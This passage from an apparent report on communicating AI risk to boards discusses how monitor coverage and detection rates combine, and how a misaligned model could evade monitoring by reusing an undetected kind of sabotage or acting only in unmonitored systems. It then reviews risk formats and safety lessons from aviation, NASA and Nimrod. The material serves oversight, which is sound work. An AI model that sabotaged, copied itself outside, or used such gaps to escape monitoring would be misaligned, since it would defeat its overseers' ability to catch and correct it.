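In the example, *c* × *d* is 0.54, so one attempt has a 54% chance of raising an alarm. Four attempts have about a 96% chance of raising at least one. The company could tell its board that a model would be unlikely to misbehave four times without anyone noticing, provided reviewers recognise the alarm as real.

The argument becomes much weaker at low coverage. The table applies a 90% detection rate to some of the sampling rates in Anthropic's report:

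| Coverage | At least one alarm in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 37% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 16% |

At 0.2% coverage, a model could make 100 attempts with only about a 16% chance that the monitor would flag any of them, and it would have to make almost 1,700 before that chance reached 95%. The claim that "staff would detect at least one attempt" may therefore be true of one area and false of another in the same company. These figures are not estimates for Anthropic, whose monitors overlap and which has other safeguards.

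The formula also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught, which is often wrong. Suppose the 90% detection rate means that the monitor always recognises nine kinds of sabotage out of ten and never recognises the tenth. A model that keeps using the tenth kind will never raise an alarm. If the model picks one kind at random and keeps using it, the chance of catching it can't rise above 90%, however many attempts it makes. Coverage has the same problem if the company always examines the same 60% of its systems, because a model that works only in the other 40% is never monitored. Examining a random 60% of sessions instead gives each new attempt another chance of being discovered.

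Tests also overstate the detection rate when the planted attacks are easier to catch than real ones. If the monitor detects 90% of planted attacks but only 30% of real ones, the chance of catching at least one of four attempts in the example falls from 96% to 55%.

Repeated attempts may be easier to catch than the formula implies, because after a first discovery staff can search their records for similar behaviour and find attempts that the monitor missed. Anthropic did this when it looked for more cybersecurity incidents. The search helps only if the company has kept the records and the first discovery comes early enough. Some harms, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, might need only one successful attempt. For those, the board should look at the chance of stopping a single attempt.

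A developer that relies on this argument could therefore state how many attempts it thinks a serious harm would take, and give the chance of catching one in the least-monitored area where that harm could happen. If it can't estimate that number, it could show the result for 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

### What can a board be told about known weaknesses?

Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers have found gaps in developers' monitoring. Developers have good reasons not to publish the details, which could help an attacker or a misaligned model. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company described specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

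Companies can also withhold information for commercial reasons. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, as well as text that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Readers can't judge these redactions without seeing the missing text, so Anthropic showed the full text to METR and an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

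For its November review of Anthropic's August report, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything from the review and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. It wrote that it had described all the redactions important to its conclusions. Readers then know roughly how much the hidden material matters, without learning anything that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar rule. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

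Unlike the public, a board can receive the full version in confidence. But a technical description of a weakness is of little use to a director who can't judge how serious it is, and every extra copy increases the chance of a leak. The director mainly needs to know how many weaknesses the testers found, how many remain, what a model could do by exploiting them, and when staff expect to fix them. A company can report all of this without explaining how to get past a monitor. For example, it could write that testers found eight weaknesses in the spring, that staff have fixed six, and that agents will have no access to its most sensitive systems until the other two are fixed.

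The company should also include the effect of unfixed weaknesses in its headline figures. If one weakness could let a model avoid examination in a quarter of the covered sessions, the company should tell the board that a model exploiting it could reduce coverage from 60% to 45%, and end-to-end detection from 54% to about 41%. If the company reports the higher figures and mentions the weaknesses in a separate, redacted appendix, the director can't work out how much the weaknesses lower those figures.

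Someone independent has to confirm that such a summary is fair. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work continuously, because monitoring changes so often that findings soon go out of date, and would publish detailed reports at least every three months. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. METR's first assessment of this kind, at Anthropic in March 2026, was much smaller, with one person spending three weeks testing part of the company's monitoring.

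Anthropic has since proposed a public measure of how well people oversee AI agents' actions. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let evaluators from several outside organisations track such measures from within the company. If other developers adopted the same measure, a board could compare its company's monitoring with theirs. The developers would first have to agree on what to count, since one company may report the same coverage as 60% of sessions that another reports as 3% of tokens.

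## Which ways of presenting risk have been tested, and which work?

A developer can show a board the same estimate in a sentence, a table, a grid of small figures or a coloured chart. Researchers have compared many of these formats. Some tested whether people understood the numbers, others asked which format people liked, and a few recorded what people decided. A format can do well on one measure and badly on another.

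A trial's result also depends on what the comparison group saw. A new one-page summary will usually beat a long technical leaflet, but perhaps only because it contains better information. To test the format itself, researchers have to give both groups the same facts.

### Fact boxes and other summary tables

A fact box is a small table that compares what happens to people with and without a treatment. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed a version for prescription drugs, the drug facts box. The one for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows no meaningful benefit over a placebo across its two main trials, and gives figures for serious harms such as brain swelling or bleeding. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, reports that in randomised trials people who received drug facts boxes understood more and made better-informed choices than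 those who received standard drug information.

Some of the improvement seen with fact boxes may have come from their content rather than their format. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, note that in one such experiment the standard leaflets were long and hard to understand, and did not contain the same facts about benefits and harms as the fact box. Every earlier experiment they found favoured the fact box, which may be partly because researchers did not publish experiments in which it did no better.

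Brick and colleagues therefore ran a stricter trial. They gave 2,305 British residents information about antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccines for older adults, either in a fact box or in a text with the same content. People who saw the fact box scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on 12 questions, which means that someone with the fact box would outscore someone with the text about 61% of the time. The fact box helped people at every level of education and numeracy, but six weeks later those who had seen it remembered only slightly more than those who had read the text.

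The format didn't affect which treatment people would recommend to a relative or how much they trusted the information. Both treatments had benefits and harms, and neither choice was clearly right, so this doesn't mean the format failed. Still, a company can't assume that a clearer table will change its board's decision. Directors should have the table in front of them when they vote, because people soon forgot most of what they had learned.

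The second column of a fact box is especially useful because it shows how many people have a symptom without taking the drug. If 10% of patients on a drug get headaches, a reader needs that figure to tell whether the drug is responsible. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* reports a randomised survey that compared drug facts boxes with standard leaflets on this point and found that the new formats improved understanding.

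An AI developer could use the same layout for a safeguard. The table below uses the invented monitoring figures from earlier, on the assumption that staff stop every harmful session the monitor flags.

| Of 1,000,000 agent sessions in a month | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions that nobody stops | 10 | About 5 |
| Harmless sessions that raise an alarm | 0 | 600 |

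A director can see the benefit and the drawback, and that the monitor leaves about half of the harm in place.

Fact boxes are harder to use when the numbers are very uncertain. For the flu vaccine, Brick and colleagues replaced several ranges with single central estimates, so their trial shows little about how people would read a box full of ranges. A summary-of-findings table comes closer to what a safety report needs. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, uses these tables with a column that rates how certain the evidence is for each result. Brick and colleagues list them among several short formats and conclude that it is unclear which features help readers. A certainty column would suit AI safety reports well, but readers may let the rating affect how they judge the risk itself, as people did when reading about eye protection and COVID-19.

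All these formats are popular, but research on them is limited. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies of graphs, tables and text, and its reviewers had some concerns about bias in all of them. According to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, a German guideline on health information found only two small trials of fact boxes and made no clear recommendation.

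### Icon arrays

*Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* summarises earlier research in which people often understood and remembered risks more accurately from icon arrays (grids of small symbols) than from numbers in text. Icon arrays may help people with low numeracy most. But in one clinical study, patients who saw an array as well as the numbers were worse at recalling the exact numbers shortly afterwards.

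Readers also need some skill with graphs. According to *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*, people differ substantially in this skill, and those with more of it draw more complex conclusions from graphs. A director who is good with numbers may therefore still learn little from a graph.

Icon arrays have no clear advantage over simple bar graphs. In a randomised survey about birth choices, *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, participants interpreted an icon array, a grid of 100 human figures, correctly more often than the other formats and liked it best. But *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* found that people enrolled in Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, understood bar graphs better and preferred them.

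An icon array could work very well for monitoring coverage. A grid of the 100 harmful sessions from the earlier example could show flagged, missed and unexamined sessions in three colours, and a director would immediately notice the 40 that the monitor never examines.

Icon arrays are hard to use for very rare events because they become too large. If each figure takes up two millimetres, a square array for a risk of 1 in 10,000 is 20 centimetres wide and just fits on a page. An array for 1 in a million would be two metres wide, and one for 1 in 10 million more than six. Most experiments use far larger risks. *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk* (Price, Carlock and colleagues, 2022) compared arrays with percentages in a task where people repeatedly chose whether to gamble, with a 5% to 25% chance of losing.

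Readers may also assume that an icon array shows counted cases. That can be true of a drug's side effects, where 10 out of 100 patients may have one. But a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model would either happen or not, so each icon would have to stand for an imaginary year or company, and readers could mistake a guess for a statistic.

### How a risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order

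Many directors will already know the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, usually coloured from green to red. Governments, armed forces and companies use it. A reader can see at a glance which risks are both likely and severe, but the matrix can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose a company calls a likelihood high if it is above 50%, and a loss high if it is above $50 million. It rates a risk as high if both are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

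| Hazard | Chance this year | Loss if it happens | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $35 million | Low | $14 million |
| B | 70% | $5 million | Medium | $3.5 million |
| C | 5% | $70 million | Medium | $3.5 million |

Hazard A gets the lowest rating, although its expected loss is four times that of B or C. A board might have good reason to worry more about C if losing $70 million would bankrupt the company, but it has no such reason to rank B above A.

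In this example, the more likely a hazard is, the less it costs, and the percentage and the millions always add up to 75. Among hazards that follow this pattern, every one rated "low" has a larger expected loss than any rated "medium". The company would do better by tossing a coin, which would be right half the time. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls matrices "worse than useless" for some sets of risks in which the more frequent risks are less severe. Such sets are common, because small faults tend to happen often and disasters rarely.

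Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox about fuel leaks. Under an American military standard, a leak of one ounce five times an hour would probably count as a medium risk, and a leak of ten pounds once a week as a high one. But the small leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one.

Matrices also give very different risks the same rating. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, includes a matrix that scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. In its example scales, the lowest likelihood level covers everything below 1%, and the highest severity level starts at one death or $10 million in damage. A 1 in 200 chance of a catastrophe that kills thousands would score 1 × 5, or 5. An almost certain but mild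 inconvenience would score 5 × 1, also 5. The catastrophe's score would stay the same even if the developer cut its chance from 1 in 200 to 1 in 200 million.

Better colouring can't fully solve this. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the three reasonable rules Cox started from. Every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green one. A slight increase in a risk should not move it straight from green to red. Equal risks should have the same colour, at least at the extremes. Cox proved that any matrix that follows these rules must be green across the whole row for the lowest likelihood, however severe the harm.

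The main reason is that the lowest row goes down to zero likelihood. Even its most severe cell therefore contains some risks smaller than some in the green corner, where likelihood and severity are both low, so that cell can't be red. The second and third rules then exclude yellow as well. A designer could still colour "very unlikely catastrophe" red, and a board might well want that, but the colours would no longer follow likelihood multiplied by severity, and the company should explain what they do mean.

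How much this matters in practice is less certain. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, checked Cox's concern against real data on infections from blood transfusions. They confirmed that a matrix can mislead in this way, but found the problem limited in their data, and they consider matrices useful for starting a discussion. Krisper would replace matrices with numerical estimates that include ranges. Krisper's advice seems better for catastrophic misalignment, because those risks fall in the corner that a matrix handles worst, even though the ranges will be wide.

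### Do people read matrices correctly?

Many matrices have axes that rise in multiples. In Britain's National Risk Register, a government list of threats to the country, each likelihood level is about five times as likely as the one below it. If the levels are labelled 1 to 5, a reader may think that level 4 is twice as likely as level 2, when it is about 25 times as likely. Experts have trouble with such scales too. In a survey of professional ecologists, 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% correctly interpreted graphs with axes that rose in multiples.

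*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites that survey and reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants compared flood risks, for example by judging which of two risks a local council had reduced more. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix answered 7.6 of 18 questions correctly on average, and people with a short paragraph of text answered 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right did slightly better than those with text, averaging 7.75.

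Changing the labels helped much more. In the second experiment, some participants saw the levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, and the others saw them numbered 1 to 5. The first group scored 10.4 on average and the second scored 7.6. The first group could work out some answers from the labels alone, such as how many times more likely one risk was than another, but most of the difference remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out.

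The new labels also worked without a matrix. People who read them in a paragraph, with a separate key, scored 10.9, about as high as any group that saw a matrix. A company could therefore get most of the benefit by stating clearly how much larger one risk is than another.

More people preferred the labels from 1 to 5 (42%) than the new labels (35%), even though the new labels were easier to understand. People who had used the new labels during the experiment liked both about equally. A developer that asks its directors which format they prefer may therefore choose the one they understand less well.

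The matrices in these experiments were simpler than those in a real board paper, because each showed only one or two risks. The lowest likelihood band covered everything below 1 in 500, so participants never had to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. In the first experiment, the format made no detectable difference to participants who had used matrices before, but there were too few of them to be sure it had no effect. Many directors have also used matrices before, so this uncertainty applies to them.

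Colour can distort decisions as well. *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, describes further studies in which people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. Suppose risks of 25% or more are red and those in the band below are yellow. Cutting a risk from 26% to 24% turns it yellow, but a cut 30 times as large, from 90% to 30%, leaves it red. A developer could exploit this by proposing safeguards that reduce a risk just enough to change its colour.

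Highly numerate people were the most likely to make this mistake, so a board can't rely on its most numerate members to notice it. The Winton Centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

### Comparisons and risk ladders

A risk ladder lists known risks in order of size and marks where the new one belongs. This gives readers several of the comparisons they need to judge very small risks.

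A risk ladder is most informative when the risks on it are similar. For example, a board could reasonably compare the chance that a power fault will close a data centre with the chances of a flood or a fire there, because the losses are similar, the same company bears them, and it accepts all three risks for the same reason.

Comparing an AI catastrophe with driving is less fair. Drivers choose to drive, benefit from it and can reduce the danger by taking care. People harmed by a misaligned model might never have used it or had any say in its release. A developer who writes that the risk is "lower than that of driving to work" implies that these people have accepted a similar trade-off.

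The choice of unit can mislead even more. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance this year of a disaster that would kill 1,000 random Americans. In a population of about 340 million, each person's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 3.4 billion, over 300,000 times lower than their chance of dying on the roads. Both figures are correct, but the comparison makes a serious risk look negligible. A board decides whether to accept the risk of the whole disaster, so it needs to know the chance of the event and the number of people it would kill.

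A developer could instead compare the estimate with the board's own limit for a harm of that severity, or with the estimate for its previous model. The developer should also mark the estimate's whole range on the ladder. The earlier sabotage estimate, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, would cover several rungs, so a director would see that nobody knows whether the risk belongs near the top or the bottom.

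### Has anyone tested AI documents on decision makers?

A brief search of research papers found no trial in which directors, officials or legislators read an AI safety case, a risk report or a system card (a developer's account of a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards). Such a trial may exist elsewhere. The most similar trials used different documents and participants from other groups.

In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues designed a one-page card that sets out an AI system's uses, benefits, risks and safeguards. They tested it on 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each participant read a card about one system and a fuller report about another. After each document, they wrote an email and recommended for or against using the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing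 which document the writer had read.

| Group | Email score with the report | Email score with the card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 70% |

People also finished faster with the card. Compliance experts took about seven and a half minutes with it, compared with almost ten with the report. This is good evidence that a short document can help people find and use arguments, but a well-argued email can still recommend the wrong decision. The scores did not measure whether people understood how likely a harm was. Both systems were also ordinary, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates.

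Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision, and Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards can replace detailed reports. In a study they cite of another kind of AI summary, people found a short version easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less.

In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring decisions by asking 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two AI models for a media task. People chose more cautiously and explained their choices better when they had a report describing each model's risks and possible safeguards than when they had ordinary model cards, the short documents that usually accompany AI models. But only 14% of 450,000 model cards mention risks, so the added information may explain the caution better than the layout does.

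Neither trial involved a tiny, uncertain chance of catastrophe. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) criticises existing AI impact cards for giving little information about uncertainty, even when they cover likelihood and severity. It calls for more research combining what is known about how people understand risk and how they understand AI.

There are proposals for presenting safety cases, but no results from readers. Barrett and colleagues suggested a "safety-case on a page" for some audiences, along with their confidence chart. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes tests of whether a decision maker understands a safety case. It works through the method for an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but the tests have not yet been tried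 on anyone.

### How the formats compare

The evidence in this table is about how well people understood the risk, except where it mentions decisions. The last column is a judgement, because none of the experiments tested a risk as rare, severe and poorly measured as catastrophic misalignment.

| Format | Error it corrects | Evidence | Tested on | Fit for a rare, severe, poorly measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
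| Likelihood word with its range in brackets | Readers attach different chances to the same word | Strong | Members of the public in many countries | Good, if the range is the developer's own estimate |
| Natural frequencies | Ignoring the base rate | Strong, though most people still get the answer wrong | Students, doctors, lawyers | Good for monitoring alarms, poor where nobody has counts |
| Fact box | Seeing a figure with nothing beside it for comparison | Fairly strong, with no effect on decisions in the strictest trial | Members of the public | Fair, if it includes ranges and the quality of the evidence |
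| Icon array | Noticing only the cases where harm occurs | Fairly strong against text, no clear advantage over bar graphs | Patients and members of the public | Good for monitoring coverage, poor for risks far below 1 in 1,000 |
| Standard risk matrix | Looking at likelihood or severity alone | Weak, with little or no advantage over text | Members of the British public | Poor, because very different risks share a cell |
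| Labels that rise in multiples | Treating every step on a scale as equal | One large experiment | Members of the British public | Fair, if the scale goes low enough |
| Comparison or risk ladder | Failing to tell very small chances apart | Some experiments, which needed detailed comparisons | People judging a chemical plant | Fair beside harms of similar severity, misleading beside everyday risks |
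| One-page AI summary | Losing the main points in a long report | One trial, which scored written recommendations | Developers, compliance experts, members of the public | Unknown |

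## How do other safety-critical fields put residual risk before decision makers?

Other industries have spent decades reporting small chances of disaster to senior people, and have learned how to do it mostly from accidents rather than experiments. An accident can show how one way of reporting risk failed, but it rarely proves that its replacement works better.

### Aviation gives each word a number

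An aircraft maker has to show that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it is. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, sets these limits:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest likelihood allowed | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress or injuries among passengers | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
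| Hazardous | Serious injury or death for a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA also defines the terms without numbers. An "extremely improbable" failure is one that is not expected to happen to any aircraft of that type during its working life. Regulators designed this scale for rare events, whereas the climate and intelligence scales have no separate word for chances far below 1 in 100.

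The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking each hazard against that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, one in a billion per flight hour.

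The limit applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one model each fly 50,000 hours, or 50 million hours in total. One type of catastrophic failure at the limit has about a 5% chance of happening in that time. A hundred such types would cause five disasters on average. A manager who reads "extremely improbable" beside every item on a list could easily miss this. Anthropic's misalignment assessment covers eight routes to catastrophe, so its board also needs the total risk from all eight.

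No manufacturer can confirm a one-in-a-billion figure by testing, because the rule of three would require about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, 60 times the total hours flown by the whole fleet in the example. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. If a system and its backup each fail about once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours, provided the failures are independent. The FAA therefore expects companies to look for shared causes of failure, such as a fire that could destroy both systems or a design mistake in both.

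The FAA requires more than a good calculation. As a rule, it does not accept a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer says that failure is. It also won't accept the one-in-a-billion figure if experience shows that the failure can happen. The Concorde limits are still in use because aircraft designed this way have had acceptable safety records.

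Aviation's terms for probability have reliable meanings partly because companies calculate the probabilities by similar methods, so "extremely remote" means much the same from one manufacturer to another. Regulators can also compare the results with decades of flying. An AI developer could use the same terms, but its "extremely improbable" would have neither shared methods nor a comparable record behind it.

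### Britain agrees the limit before it sees the estimate

Aviation regulators decide what is safe enough, so a manufacturer's directors don't have to. Britain uses a similar approach for factories, chemical plants and nuclear power stations, but leaves more room for judgement.

In 1986, after a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. He thought these judgements should rest on public opinion, but that the public had too little information to form one. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 after a consultation, extended the approach to other industries.

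The framework divides risks into three regions, according to one person's chance of dying in a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where a major accident could happen, explains what a company must do in each:

| One person's yearly risk of death | Region | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Intolerable | Reduce it, almost regardless of cost |
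| Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Show, for this site, that it has done everything reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Follow good practice that is relevant and up to date |

Suppose each of a chemical plant's 100 workers has a 1 in 500 chance of dying in an accident there this year. That is twice the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the company has to reduce the risk and can't argue that the improvements are too expensive.

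Now suppose the company gets the risk down to 1 in 20,000, a level at which cost matters. A new shut-off valve would halve the remaining risk, preventing an average of 0.05 deaths over 20 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £100,000. The company would still have to install the valve if it cost £150,000, because it can refuse only when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. It could probably refuse if the valve cost £5 million.

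A director at this plant needs to know which region a risk of 1 in 20,000 falls in and what the company must then do. They don't have to judge whether the number is large, which most people can't do by intuition. The limit also existed before the estimate, which matters because a company that sees its estimate first can always decide that the risk is low enough.

A limit on each person's risk can permit a disaster that would kill many people. In the earlier example of a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 random Americans, each person's risk was about 1 in 3.4 billion, thousands of times smaller than the British "broadly acceptable" limit for individuals. HSE therefore assesses accidents that kill many people separately. It has proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its chance at a single site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The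 AI laws in California and New York set no comparable limit on likelihood.

People can also misuse the limits. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues draw on their experience as safety consultants to criticise industry practice in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. People may be tempted to treat a limit as a target and stop work as soon as the estimate drops below it. The duty to keep reducing the risk while reasonably practicable exists partly to prevent this. In June 2025, HSE was revising its advice to inspectors on that duty, but said it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

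### How NASA's managers lost sight of the risk

A limit helps only if the person who applies it receives an honest estimate. NASA twice lost a space shuttle and its seven crew members after senior managers either did not hear engineers' doubts or were not persuaded by them.

NASA lost its first shuttle, Challenger, in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

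Engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines, engineers at the manufacturer estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent engineer thought it was 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000. Anyone who received just one of these figures would not have known how much the specialists disagreed.

NASA officials pointed to their history of success, but the shuttle had flown only 24 times before the accident. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was about a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record was almost no evidence against the engineers' figure. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

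Officials also treated warning signs as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case through a third of the seal's radius. An experiment had shown that a seal failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. If a new bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

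At NASA, a cracked turbine blade at first counted as an engine failure. After cracks turned up in many blades, some people there proposed counting only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An AI developer could likewise report no "serious incidents" by narrowing its definition of the term. A board therefore needs to know when a definition has changed since the last report, and what the results would have been under the old definition.

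### The slide about Columbia's wing

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered through the hole and the shuttle broke up. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives as much weight to NASA's organisation and history as to the foam.

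While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model and presented the results on slides. The title of one was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which sounds like good news. On the last line, below several levels of bullet points, the engineers gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The foam was therefore about 640 times larger than the pieces used to calibrate the model. (Later analysis reduced this to about 400 times.)

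The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on Edward Tufte, an expert in presenting information, who had analysed the slide. He noticed that the engineers had used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from a barely relevant test result to damage that would kill everyone aboard. The board could understand how a senior manager might read the slide without realising that lives were in danger.

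The key fact was disclosed, but the title suggested the opposite conclusion. A better title would have been "The foam was 640 times larger than anything we tested, so we can't tell whether the wing is safe". An AI developer faces the same choice when it has tested its monitor only on attacks much simpler than the ones it fears. It can put "90% detection" in the heading and the limitation at the bottom, or put the limitation in the heading.

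Information was also lost as it moved up the organisation. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes even after cuts, but the managers in charge of the mission discussed it for only three. Worried emails from other engineers never reached those managers. The engineers were expected to prove that the shuttle was in danger, but managers refused their request for images of the wing that could have proved it. The board thought managers should instead have demanded proof that the shuttle was safe.

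### Who could waive a safety rule?

NASA formally accepted many risks by granting waivers for parts that it couldn't redesign or replace. Its list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. About three-quarters of these, 3,233, had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers hadn't been reviewed in ten years. A risk could therefore remain accepted long after the reasons for accepting it were out of date.

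The shuttle programme controlled these waivers as well as cost and schedule. The board recommended moving control of the waivers to an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that each shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA later set up technical authorities independent of programme managers. Under its current rules, a manager whose decision would leave people exposed to additional danger needs both the agreement of these authorities and the consent of the people exposed.

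It is hard to tell how much the changes helped. NASA lost no shuttle in the 22 flights after Columbia, but at the programme's overall loss rate, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been about 72%.

### How the Nimrod's safety case became paperwork

In 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. All 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the people responsible for it believed was complete.

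Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod accident for the UK government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from his review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It still missed the most important dangers. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. NASA's officials had made the same mistake with a much shorter record.

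The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the safety case and left about 40% of the hazards "Open", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was among those that nobody had dealt with properly. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's summary, the company let its customers believe the task was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that officials signed the case off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

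Officials did not need technical training to ask how many hazards were still open. A count on the first page would have shown them that the work was unfinished, and a short list of the worst open hazards would have shown them where to look.

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases were generally too long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some consultants padded them to justify their fees and give the reports a "thud factor". Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew its safety case existed. He also warned that the diagrams engineers use to lay out safety arguments, some of them several yards long, can lead readers to mistake complexity for quality.

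He recommended one concise document for each type of aircraft, supported by a single list of risks. The armed forces or their regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and mechanics, and update it throughout the aircraft's life. He wanted to call it a "risk case", so that the people writing it would look for dangers instead of assuming the aircraft was safe. He also endorsed advice from researchers at the University of York that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should show where work remains.

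The government accepted nearly all of his 84 recommendations and created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. FlightGlobal reported that within six weeks the new authority had told "duty holders", the people who answer for the safety of particular aircraft, that they were legally accountable for their actions. The chain of responsibility now starts with the heads of the armed services. But Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence rejected the "risk case".

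According to the MAA External Audit Panel (2017), a 2014 audit found that the authority was effective and had carried out Haddon-Cave's recommendations as intended. This does not show that the reforms prevented accidents. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed the use of safety cases in British industries and cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases are an effective tool for regulators.

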